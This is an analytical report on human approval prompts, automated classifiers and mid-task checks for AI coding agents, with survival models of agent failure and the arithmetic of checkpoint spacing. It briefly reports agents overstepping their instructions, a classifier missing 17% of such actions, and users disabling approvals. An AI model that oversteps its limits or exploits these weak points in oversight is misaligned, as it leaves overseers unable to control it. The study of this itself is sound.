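| Rule | Approvals, 5 steps | Approvals, 200 steps | Total time, 5 steps | Total time, 200 steps |
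|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 5 | 200 | 17.5 minutes | 310 minutes |
| 16% of steps | 0.8 on average | 32 | 13.3 minutes | 142 minutes |
| One risky action per task | 1 | 1 | 13.5 minutes | 111 minutes |
| One approval of a plan | 1 | 1 | 17.5 minutes | 115 minutes |
| Every 30 minutes of agent work | 0 | 3 | 12.5 minutes | 113 minutes |

The 16% comes from Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which reports that a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The sandbox, a barrier enforced by the operating system, let Claude Code read files and write inside the project folder without asking, but blocked network access by default. The cost of the remaining prompts still grows linearly with the number of steps, but the ceiling drops from 3 to 1.32.

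If gates are placed only at risky actions, the delay depends on how many risky actions a task contains. A task with *k* of them takes *kw* longer, regardless of how many ordinary steps it has. On the booking website, the email fix may have one risky action, putting the change live. The time-zone project may have three, such as converting the live bookings, putting the new code live and sending corrected notices to customers. One approval makes the five-step email fix 8% slower, while three approvals make the 200-step time-zone project 3% slower. Because the relative delay is smaller for the longer task, premise 1 fails for this kind of design.

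The number of approvals can also grow with the number of steps when each step carries its own risk. An agent that publishes 200 help pages one at a time takes 200 public actions, although one approval might cover them all if it publishes them together. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, which would mean an average of fewer than two in a run of 200. A model classified the calls, and it could not always tell real actions from tests. The average also doesn't show whether irreversible actions are more common in long tasks than in short ones.

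Claude Code now uses software to make much of the decision about which actions are risky. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. A language model classifier checks shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do more harm. Its rules cover actions such as deleting stored data, sending secrets outside and deploying code to production. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. A person steps in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

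In Anthropic's initial tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, false alarms alone would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. This design leaves people with almost no approvals to handle on long runs, but it does so by replacing their judgement with the classifier's.

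Approving a plan takes about the same time however many steps the task has, if the plan stays short. It therefore adds proportionally more time to small jobs, and in the table it slows the five-step task as much as five separate approvals would. The approval covers only the steps that the agent can foresee. If the agent discovers halfway through the time-zone project that the invoices depend on an old date format, it has to depart from the approved plan or ask again.

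When an agent stops for approval at fixed times, the number of approvals grows with the length of the run, but the added time stays small relative to the work. A one-minute check after every 30 minutes of work adds at most 3.3%, and unlike with stepwise approval, this percentage doesn't rise when the agent gets faster. A faster agent does more between stops, about 150 steps instead of 60 if each step takes 12 seconds instead of 30, so each one-minute check has to cover more work.

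Users can also write standing rules in advance, though people may not use them to decide much. One group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and 81% of their choices were "ask". Prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but total time, including writing the rules, fell only from 142 to 129 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. Yan expects the saving to grow over longer use because people write the rules only once. The group also stopped only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, compared with 60% among people who were asked to approve every action. Participants had approved most of the unwanted actions that got through.

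### How people use approval prompts

Commercial products give users a starker choice than the table suggests. Michael and Roesner (2026) found in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that the alternative to frequent prompts is often an automated reviewer that users have little or no control over. Many people given that choice stop answering prompts.

In Anthropic's usage study, people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose gradually to above 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Watching removes the delay at each approval but still takes the user's attention.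 A developer spends 110 minutes on the 200-step run if they watch all of it, and ten minutes if they walk away while it runs.

Many users appear to have gone further than watching and removed some approval prompts in advance. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

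The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed below a minute. At 30 seconds a step, a 45-minute turn has 90 steps, and approving each one would add an hour and a half if each approval took a minute. A turn of median length has one or two steps, so approvals would add only a minute or two. In early 2026, approving every step would therefore have caused long delays in only a very small share of turns.

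In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that the autonomy they gave agents varied more between developers than between development activities. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reading the final code carefully can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

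*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often automatic approval causes damage, but they do show that some users switched to it because a single session could produce hundreds of prompts.

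### Protection from a gate that is almost always accepted

An approval gate can be useful even if people accept almost every request. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer accepts 97% of all requests. The gate's usefulness depends on how often people reject the dangerous ones, and measuring that from ordinary usage data requires a separate judgement of which requests were dangerous.

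Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline with session length. Anthropic had a product decision to defend, and the testers were working on an artificial project with nothing of their own at risk. But low stakes alone can't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes were equally low at the start.

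People did much better in the two academic experiments. Hossain and colleagues' participants, who saw only a short description of each request, rejected 45% of the unsafe ones. Yan's participants rejected 60% of unwanted requests when every action needed their approval. But half of the requests in Hossain's experiment were unsafe and seven of the 18 in Yan's were unwanted, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. Dangerous requests are presumably rare in ordinary work, so Anthropic's test was more realistic in this respect. The tasks and participants also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that rarity made people careless.

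If Anthropic's rates held in the 200-step run, the developer would catch 17% of dangerous commands up to the fiftieth prompt and 5% after that, which gives an 8% chance of catching one at a random step. On a five-step task, the chance would be 17%. Stepwise approval would take 40 times as many minutes on the long task, and the developer would be about half as likely to catch a given dangerous command.

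A reviewer who has stopped reading probably answers faster, which makes approval gates look less burdensome. Any estimate of the time approvals take in practice therefore depends on how much checking people do. Users may not notice when the checking is weak. Yan's participants felt equally in control under all the designs, including the one that let the most unwanted actions through.

Reviewers' attention may also decline over months. In a study by Yu and colleagues, as reviewers gained experience with agents' pull requests, their approval rate rose from 28% to 42% and their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the increased trust, but the study did not directly measure code quality.

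People do push back when a request gives them something substantial to judge. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people were reading. A plan also comes once, before the work starts, when the reviewer hasn't yet answered dozens of prompts. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

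## How agent failures accumulate over a long task

If the developer drops the approval gates, the outcome of her time-zone project depends on whether the agent finishes it without an uncorrected error. A long unattended run is riskier than a short one because it gives the agent more chances to make such an error. How much riskier depends on whether the risk in each additional hour stays the same, falls or rises as the work goes on. The leading answer has changed since 2025, and it may not be possible to settle the question with the best-known data.

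### Survival and hazard

Survival analysis is the statistical study of how long things last before they fail. For an AI agent, survival at a given point in a task is the share of runs that have had no fatal error so far. Hazard is the chance of a fatal error in the next hour among the runs that have survived to that point.

If 841 of 1,000 runs get through the first hour and 707 get through the second, survival after two hours is 71%. The hazard in the second hour is 16%, because 134 of the 841 runs that reached it failed during it. Hours here measure how long the work would take a human, as in METR's horizons.

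### A constant hazard

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggested that the hazard might simply stay the same. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compared agents to radioactive atoms, which are equally likely to decay in the next minute however long they have already lasted. An agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life. If *h* is that horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

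S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

An agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks, 25% of eight-hour tasks and 6% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its horizon at another success rate *p* is *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5, where *h* is the 50% horizon. That is about 1.3 hours at 80%, 36 minutes at 90% and 3.5 minutes at 99%. This agent would fail 75% of the time on the eight-hour time-zone project and about 3% of the time on the ten-minute email fix.

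The model explains why an agent that can do a day's work is less likely to complete two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right and the same chance on Tuesday, it has a 25% chance of getting both right. Ord reasons that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole. The smaller tasks needn't be equal in length. An hour of work could be six ten-minute tasks or a twenty-minute task followed by forty one-minute tasks, and the chance of success would depend only on the total length.

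Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, even though his had one adjustable number instead of two. With an exponential curve, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. Ord claimed only that the pattern was roughly right on METR's tasks, and asked for a formal test.

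METR's human testers didn't fit this pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would put their success rate at about 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. They may have been better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes. Ord also pointed out that pooling people of different ability would produce the same slow decline even if each person had a constant hazard. A footnote that later proved very important extends this point to tasks, since some may be harder per minute than others.

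The web version of the essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), adds that halving the hazard at every point in a task doubles the horizon at every success rate, a result that doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. METR had found that the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days, which suggests that newer models make fewer fatal errors throughout a task. This evidence is weaker because the two horizons are not fully independent estimates. METR (2026) explains that its curve has too few parameters to fit them separately.

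### From hours to steps

The same reasoning applies to steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any error makes the task fail, it succeeds on a task of *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. Its 50% horizon is ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that small gains in accuracy can produce large gains in the length of task an agent can complete. The last two columns apply the formula to the five-step email fix and the 200-step time-zone project.

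| Accuracy per step | 50% horizon | Success on 5 steps | Success on 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 59% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 95% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 99.5% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 99.95% | 98% |

Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly be noticeable on the email fix, but it would turn the time-zone project from a likely failure into a likely success. On these assumptions, there is reason to expect autonomy to be valuable mostly on long tasks, though only once step accuracy is very high.

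Real agents sometimes notice and repair a mistake, so the hazard is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors they fail to repair. With errors on 1% of steps and no repairs, the 50% horizon is 69 steps. If the agent repairs 20% of its errors, the horizon rises to about 86 steps. If it repairs 90%, the horizon rises to 693 steps, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors.

Measured repair rates vary widely. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two sets of tool-use tasks. A stronger model acting as judge found errors in 79% of the runs on one set and 96% on the other, and the agent recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps. Command-line agents did better in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), where 39% to 44% of successful runs on 36 tasks contained an error that the agent then repaired.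 That count excludes runs where repair failed, so it shows that agents can recover from many errors but not how often they do.

Agents often don't notice errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of failures and controls, describes a benchmark that put agents into 2,250 desktop sessions that had already gone wrong. They recognised the error at most 44% of the time. In another collection of failed runs, the root cause lay a median of 48 steps before the end. An unattended agent can therefore carry on long after the error that ruins its work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that agents fail on long runs because they can't see or undo the first error, and that this matters more than how often they make errors.

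### Models that copy their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure was a mistake in carrying out a known procedure.

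All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. By turn 15, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of an error-free run. For a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. With an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length alone did some harm. When they added errors, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and another wrong sum is a plausible continuation of a record full of them.

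The two effects affect the hazard differently. The hazard is the chance of an error on the next turn given none so far, so it rises when accuracy after an error-free record falls. In very large models, that accuracy barely fell over 100 turns. Self-conditioning starts only after a first error, so it can't change the outcome of a task in which that error is fatal. It can do harm in tasks that tolerate small errors, because each one makes a serious error more likely.

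Increasing model size did not fix self-conditioning, but reasoning did. The versions of Qwen3 that write out their thinking before answering stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do longer tasks in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. If GPT-5's accuracy was the same for every addition, this result implies that it got more than 99.98% of them right.

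Nearly all current agents reason in this way, so the laboratory form of self-conditioning is probably a minor cause of their failures, but something like it may persist in messier work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating a failed search or basing a plan on a false record of progress. They acknowledge that it is hard to judge objectively which steps in such runs are correct.

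### Ord's change of mind

Nine months after proposing the constant hazard, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave it up. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a second number, the shape *k*:

S(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's original formula. When *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, as it does for a newborn animal after its first days. When *k* is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a machine that wears out. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every AI model. Most were around 0.6, with little change from older models to newer ones, while the human testers were at about 0.37.

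The table compares these values with a constant and a rising hazard, for a 50% horizon of four hours in every column.

| Task length | *k* = 0.37 (humans) | *k* = 0.6 (agents) | *k* = 1 (constant) | *k* = 2 (rising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 81% | 90% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% | 84% | 96% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 41% | 35% | 25% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 31% | 20% | 6% | under 0.01% |

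With a lower shape, an agent does better on tasks longer than its horizon and worse on shorter ones. Compared with Ord's first model, this gives the time-zone project a higher chance of success and the email fix a lower one. For the autonomy hypothesis, this moves some of the risk of unattended work from long tasks to short ones.

Ord was persuaded because the shape parameter was clearly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, since a two-parameter curve always fits at least as well as the one-parameter curve it includes as a special case. METR's own curve, which also has two parameters, fitted slightly better than the Weibull. Claude Opus 4.5 also puzzled Ord. Its 80% horizon was short relative to its 50% horizon, which should mean a lower shape parameter, closer to that of humans, but the estimate was similar to those for other models.

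### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Hamilton's fits describe how success differs between short tasks and long ones. Ord read them as describing what happens during a task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the differences between short and long tasks don't imply what happens during a task.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard for an agent and half are easy. The agent has a half-life of one hour on hard tasks and sixteen hours on easy ones. Both hazards are constant, so within either kind of task, the agent's risk of failing at any moment does not fall as it works.

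| Task length | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |
| 16 hours | almost 0% | 50% | 25% |

With a single constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The average success rate of 36% at eight hours would then fall to 13% at sixteen hours, but it is actually 25%. Hard tasks account for most of the early failures, and almost all the later successes are on easy tasks. As a result, in the last column alone, the hazard appears to fall from 27% in the first hour to under 5% in the ninth.

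Demographers have known about this effect for decades, and Zhao shows how far it applies to time horizons. A suitable mixture of constant hazards would exactly reproduce any METR curve with a slope *b* of 1 or less, or any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less. If each task has its own difficulty, the same METR curve could also come from tasks whose hazard has any shape *k* above *b*, so the curve sets a lower limit on *k* but no upper limit. The agent used earlier to explain METR's method had a slope of 0.86, so its hazard within a task could be falling slightly, constant or rising steeply. More data of the same kind would not narrow this range. Zhao also simulated tasks of varying difficulty with constant hazards, and a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's typical value for real agents.

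A firm that only wants to know which lengths of task to hand over doesn't need to know what causes the failures, because the average success rate at eight hours is the same whatever the cause. The cause matters if the firm can do more than launch a single run. For example, it could try again after a failure, but that helps less if the first run failed because the task is hard.

### Running the same task twice

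Repeated runs provide information that the curve doesn't. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, two independent runs both succeed with probability *p*². With a constant hazard, that equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long, and this still holds after averaging over easy and hard tasks. In the example above, two runs on a four-hour task both succeed 0.4% of the time if the task is hard and 71% of the time if it is easy. The average is 36%, the same as for one run on an eight-hour task.

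This gives a test of whether the hazard is constant. The rate at which two runs of a task both succeed will match the rate at which a single run succeeds on some longer task. If that task is twice as long, the hazard is constant. A larger factor points to a falling hazard and a smaller one to a rising hazard. In Zhao's model the factor is 2^(1/*k*), where *k* is the shape parameter, so a shape of 2 gives a factor of about 1.4.

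METR found that GPT-5 always solved a third of tasks of around two hours, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. If it solves the "sometimes" tasks half the time, a single run succeeds on 50% of all the tasks. Two runs would both succeed on all of the "always" tasks and a quarter of the "sometimes" tasks, or 42% of the total. If every task had a 50% chance, both runs would succeed only 25% of the time. On GPT-5's own fitted curve, a single run's success rate falls to 42% when tasks are about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long, well short of double. This arithmetic is crude because, with six runs per task, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time will usually look as if it always succeeds.

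Zhao ran the full test on METR's public records. For every model, none of the estimates that count as formal evidence showed a hazard clearly falling within tasks, though Zhao does not claim this proves there is no decline. For the five strongest models in METR's original suite, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the estimates suggested a rising hazard, with factors from about 1.2 to 1.35 and every 95% interval below 2.

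The result assumes that runs of the same task are independent, that the spread of difficulty is the same for long tasks as for short ones, and that METR's curve has the right form. The data can't confirm any of these assumptions. If runs shared a fault, such as a broken server, their outcomes would match too often, and the hazard would falsely appear to rise. Zhao guarded against this by comparing runs from batches started at least an hour apart, and the five results held.

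Results from METR's newer suite are less stable. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, nine of the ten strongest models appeared to have a rising hazard. When Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people, none of the ten clearly did. Few of the longest tasks have measured times, so the apparent rise may partly reflect how METR estimated the others. The case against Ord's declining hazard is much stronger than the case for a rising one.

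### The same task at several lengths

Even a sound estimate from repeated runs would describe what happens during a task only if an eight-hour task is like a four-hour task that continues for another four hours. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. METR's data can't be used to test it because each task in the suite has only one length.

Without the assumption, a shape above 1 means only that difficulty grows faster than human time. A long task might contain one part that is beyond the agent, such as converting bookings made during the hour when the clocks go back. The agent would fail at that part on every run, without a build-up of errors. This reading fits the finding that GPT-5 never solved a third of the tasks. It also seems more plausible given the size of Zhao's estimates. With a shape of 3, near the middle of the range for the five models, an agent with a 90% chance of completing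 a four-hour task would have a 43% chance if the task went on for eight hours. Errors would have to compound severely to cause that drop on their own.

The remedy depends on which reading is correct. If the hazard rises because the run gets longer and more cluttered, a fresh agent could take over halfway and start again with a low hazard. With a shape parameter of 2 and a four-hour horizon, one agent succeeds on an eight-hour project 6% of the time, while two fresh agents working four hours each would both succeed 25% of the time. If the hazard rises because the second half of the project is harder, a fresh agent would be no more likely to complete it than the original.

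Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on nested versions of the same task. For the time-zone project, one version could end when the database conversion is complete (two hours of human work), another when the calendar also works (four hours), and a third when the whole project is finished (eight hours). If the agent succeeds on 90% of the two-hour versions, a constant hazard would imply success rates of 81% at four hours and 66% at eight, while a shape of 2 would imply 66% and 19%. Researchers could also start some runs from a correct half-finished project and others from one with a planted error. This would separate the difficulty of the later work from the effects of the agent's own mistakes and its ability to recover from them.

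*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tracked three abilities through the same long laboratory runs. Models made more errors over time when judging whether they had seen a record before, largely because later steps required them to recall records from further back. They made no errors in keeping a counter, and their handling of the current record stayed about the same. Whether the risk of failure at each step rises may therefore depend on how much a task requires the agent to remember.

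Mittal (2026) makes a more widely applicable claim in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, which tested nine models on four kinds of synthetic task. Mittal concluded that the hazard accelerates within a run, because average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But these averages include steps taken after the first error, while the hazard is measured only over runs that have had no error yet. Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered from an error, so the last third contains many runs that had already gone wrong. Accuracy would therefore fall even if the hazard were constant. With a 5% hazard per step and no recovery, average accuracy in a fifteen-step run would drop from 86% over the first five steps to 51% over the last five.

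Mittal's forecasts are also inconsistent with the paper's average reliability of 61% per step. The paper projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. Averaging separate forecasts for strong and weak models might give a figure like 42%, which would be another example of the mixture effect.

Another part of the same study gives better evidence for a rising hazard. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting them one at a time, so a sixteen-link chain begins like an eight-link one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on every four-link chain, 87% of eight-link chains and 13% of sixteen-link chains, where a constant hazard would have predicted about 76%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% at eight links to 27% at sixteen, against a prediction of 44%. The published rates are consistent with only about fifteen runs at each length, and some of the decline may come from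 badly formatted tool calls, which became more common as the chains grew. All nine models are also well behind the current frontier, and Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning models would get much further along such a chain before failing.

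## What a human check in the middle of a task is worth

If a person checks an agent's work only at the end, an early mistake can ruin everything the agent builds on it before anyone notices. That wastes a few minutes on the ten-minute email fix, but it can waste the whole run on the eight-hour time-zone project. A check partway through is therefore worth more on a long task, which counts against the hypothesis that agents gain most from working alone on long tasks.

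### The work a check saves

Suppose the developer's agent has a four-hour time horizon and a constant hazard. Real agents may not have a constant hazard, but assuming one keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose also that errors stay hidden until she checks the work, and that she then spots all of them. If she finds any, the agent redoes everything since the previous check, with the same chance of success as before.

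If the checks come every *x* hours and the horizon is *h*, the agent gets through a segment without an error with probability 2^(−*x*/*h*), so it needs 2^(*x*/*h*) attempts per segment on average. A task of *T* hours then takes an average of *T* × 2^(*x*/*h*) hours of work. With a single check at the end, the eight-hour project needs four attempts on average, or 32 hours. Adding a check halfway cuts that to 16 hours. Dividing the project into four equal segments cuts it to 11.3 hours, and using eight segments cuts it to 9.5 hours.

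On average, the halfway check adds no time for the developer. With one check at the end, she expects to check four times, once per attempt. With a halfway check as well, she expects two attempts at each of the two segments, which also makes four checks.

On short tasks, a check can take longer than the work it saves. The totals in the table include six minutes for each check.

| Task length | Total with one check at the end | Total with the best number of checks | Saving |
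|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16 minutes | 16 minutes (1 check) | none |
| 1 hour | 1.3 hours | 1.3 hours (1 check) | none |
| 4 hours | 8.2 hours | 5.2 hours (6 segments) | 3 hours |
| 8 hours | 32.4 hours | 10.3 hours (11 segments) | 22 hours |
| 16 hours | 258 hours | 20.6 hours (22 segments) | 237 hours |

A check halfway through the email fix would raise its total from 16 minutes to 22. On a one-hour task a second check makes almost no difference, and on longer tasks it starts to save time. The last row is unrealistic, because a developer would step in long before an agent had failed the same project fifteen times.

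### How far apart to place the checks

Frequent checks take up time, and infrequent ones leave more work to redo. If a check costs *c*, in the same units as the work, each hour of finished work costs

(1 + *c*/*x*) × 2^(*x*/*h*)

To find the cheapest spacing, take the logarithm and set its slope to zero. This gives *x*(*x* + *c*) = *ch*/ln 2, and therefore

*x* = ½ × (√(*c*² + 4*ch*/ln 2) − *c*)

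When *c* is small compared with *h*, this is close to √(*ch*/ln 2). With a six-minute check and a four-hour horizon, the square root gives 46 minutes and the exact formula gives 43. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule, counting work in model calls instead of hours.

The formula doesn't include the length of the task, so the best interval between checks is 43 minutes for both an eight-hour project and an eighty-hour one. Checking and redoing add 29% to each hour of work in either case. With checks at that interval, the total grows in proportion to the length of the task, whereas without checks it more than doubles with every four hours added.

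The overhead shrinks as agents improve. It is roughly 2√(*c* ln 2/*h*), so a horizon four times as long cuts it in half.

| Time horizon | Best spacing | Overhead per hour of work | 8-hour project, one final check | 8-hour project, best spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 64% | over 2,000 hours | 13.1 hours |
| 4 hours | 43 minutes | 29% | 32.4 hours | 10.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 88 minutes | 14% | 11.5 hours | 9.1 hours |
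| 64 hours | 3 hours | 7% | 8.8 hours | 8.5 hours |

With a 64-hour horizon, checks during the eight-hour project save only about 17 minutes. The value of a check depends on how long the task is relative to the horizon. As agents improve, mid-task checks will become nearly pointless if people keep handing over tasks of the same size. But if people respond by handing over tasks twice as long as the new horizon, an agent working without mid-task checks will still need four attempts on average.

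Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested their rule on GPT-6 Astra with 16-step chains of arithmetic on very large numbers. Without checks, the model got about 5% of steps wrong and finished 51 of 100 chains correctly. The researchers then had a program check the work at set intervals, and counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. Of the spacings they tried, those with the lowest total count were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the rule had predicted. With a check every four steps, the model finished 99 of 100 new chains correctly. The checker never made a mistake and the steps were all alike, so the test confirms the arithmetic of redoing work but is only weak evidence about human reviewers.

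### What supercomputer operators do

Operators of large computers face a similar problem, because when a machine crashes, a long calculation loses all progress since its last save. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) gives the two classical formulas for how often to save. If saving takes time *C* and failures come every *μ* hours on average, Young's formula sets the time from one save to the next at √(2*Cμ*) + *C*. Daly's formula replaces *μ* with *μ* + *R*, where *R* is the recovery time, which makes little difference if recovery is quick.

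For an agent with a four-hour horizon, *μ* is *h*/ln 2, or about 5.8 hours. If each save takes six minutes, Young's formula gives 64 minutes of work between saves, compared with 46 from the square root above. The two differ by a factor of √2 because a crash is noticed immediately and destroys half a segment on average, while an agent's hidden error means redoing the whole segment. If the developer can find the first wrong step, the agent only needs to redo the work from there, and the best spacing moves back towards Young's.

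Some errors get past a check and surface much later. A flawed conversion of the bookings database might look fine until the first invoices go out. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) finds that when detection is very slow, the interval between saves should be at least as long as the detection delay. Aupy and colleagues show that the delay doesn't change the best interval if the operator keeps every saved state and can tell when the error happened.

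Keeping only a few saved states can be dangerous. In one of Aupy and colleagues' scenarios, the operator kept the last three. Making saves and recovery ten times as fast shortened the best interval between saves from about 100 minutes to under 35. But the risk of having no good state left rose from about 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 2, because new saves replaced the good ones before anyone noticed the error. A developer can avoid this by storing every version of a program, which takes very little storage.

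### The price of the reviewer's time

When the agent is faster, each check takes longer relative to the work. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, it does half an hour of human work in the six minutes a check takes, so *c* is 0.5 instead of 0.1. The best spacing rises to 88 minutes of human work, which the agent finishes in about 18 minutes, and the overhead rises from 29% to 73%. Even so, the eight-hour project takes about 2.8 hours with well-spaced checks, compared with 6.8 hours with only one check at the end.

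A firm that cares about money should convert *c* into money too. Suppose the developer costs $100 an hour and the agent charges $5 for work that would take a person an hour. A six-minute check then costs $10, as much as two hours of the agent's work. Three segments are cheapest, at an average of $111 for the project, compared with $200 for a single final check. A developer who counts only her own minutes would choose one or two segments, which take 24 minutes of her time on average. Eleven segments would take 75 minutes, because they need about twelve checks.

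The best spacing between checks also depends on how review time grows with the amount of work. Zhao, Guo and colleagues show that if review time is strictly proportional to the amount of work, the best policy is to check after every step, because many small reviews take no longer in total than one large one. Frequent checks waste time when each one also takes a fixed amount of time, regardless of how much work it covers. If the developer needs another 15 minutes to get back into her own work after each six-minute check, the best spacing rises from 43 minutes to 75.

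### Reviewers who miss errors

Real reviewers also miss errors. Suppose the developer catches 90% of faulty segments, never rejects good work and never rechecks work she has accepted. Any error she misses ruins the project. With one check at the end of the eight-hour project, an attempt is right 25% of the time and wrong but accepted 7.5% of the time, so accepted work is right 25/32.5 = 77% of the time. With a check after each of four segments, each accepted segment is right 96% of the time and the whole project is right 85% of the time.

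More checks bring little further improvement. However often she checks, the probability that accepted work is right can't exceed 2^(−0.1*T*/*h*). That limit is 87% for this project, 76% for a sixteen-hour project and 99.7% for the ten-minute fix. Imperfect reviewers can therefore contain the amount of repeated work on long tasks, but the accepted work is still less likely to be right as tasks get longer.

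Checks add little when the reviewer is careless. Anthropic's testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the developer caught errors in finished work at that rate, accepted work would be right 28% of the time with one final check and 29% with four, compared with 25% with no checks. She may pay closer attention when reviewing a finished segment than when approving single commands, and eleven reviews in a day are far fewer than the dozens of prompts after which the testers did worst.

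A second reviewer helps only if the two overlook different errors. Suppose a colleague also catches 90% of errors. If the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both, and a single joint check at the end makes accepted work right 97% of the time. If they miss the same errors, the figure stays at 77%. Zhao, Guo and colleagues' formulas account for such dependence and for correct work that reviewers reject. When several people must agree to accept work, they reject more correct work, which the agent then has to redo.

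### When redoing the work is not enough

In the example so far, the agent has had a fresh chance of success each time it redid a segment. But agents fail some tasks every time, as GPT-5 did on about a third of METR's roughly two-hour tasks. If one quarter of the time-zone project is a task the agent always fails, redoing it won't help. The check is then useful because the developer learns from it which part she has to correct or do herself.

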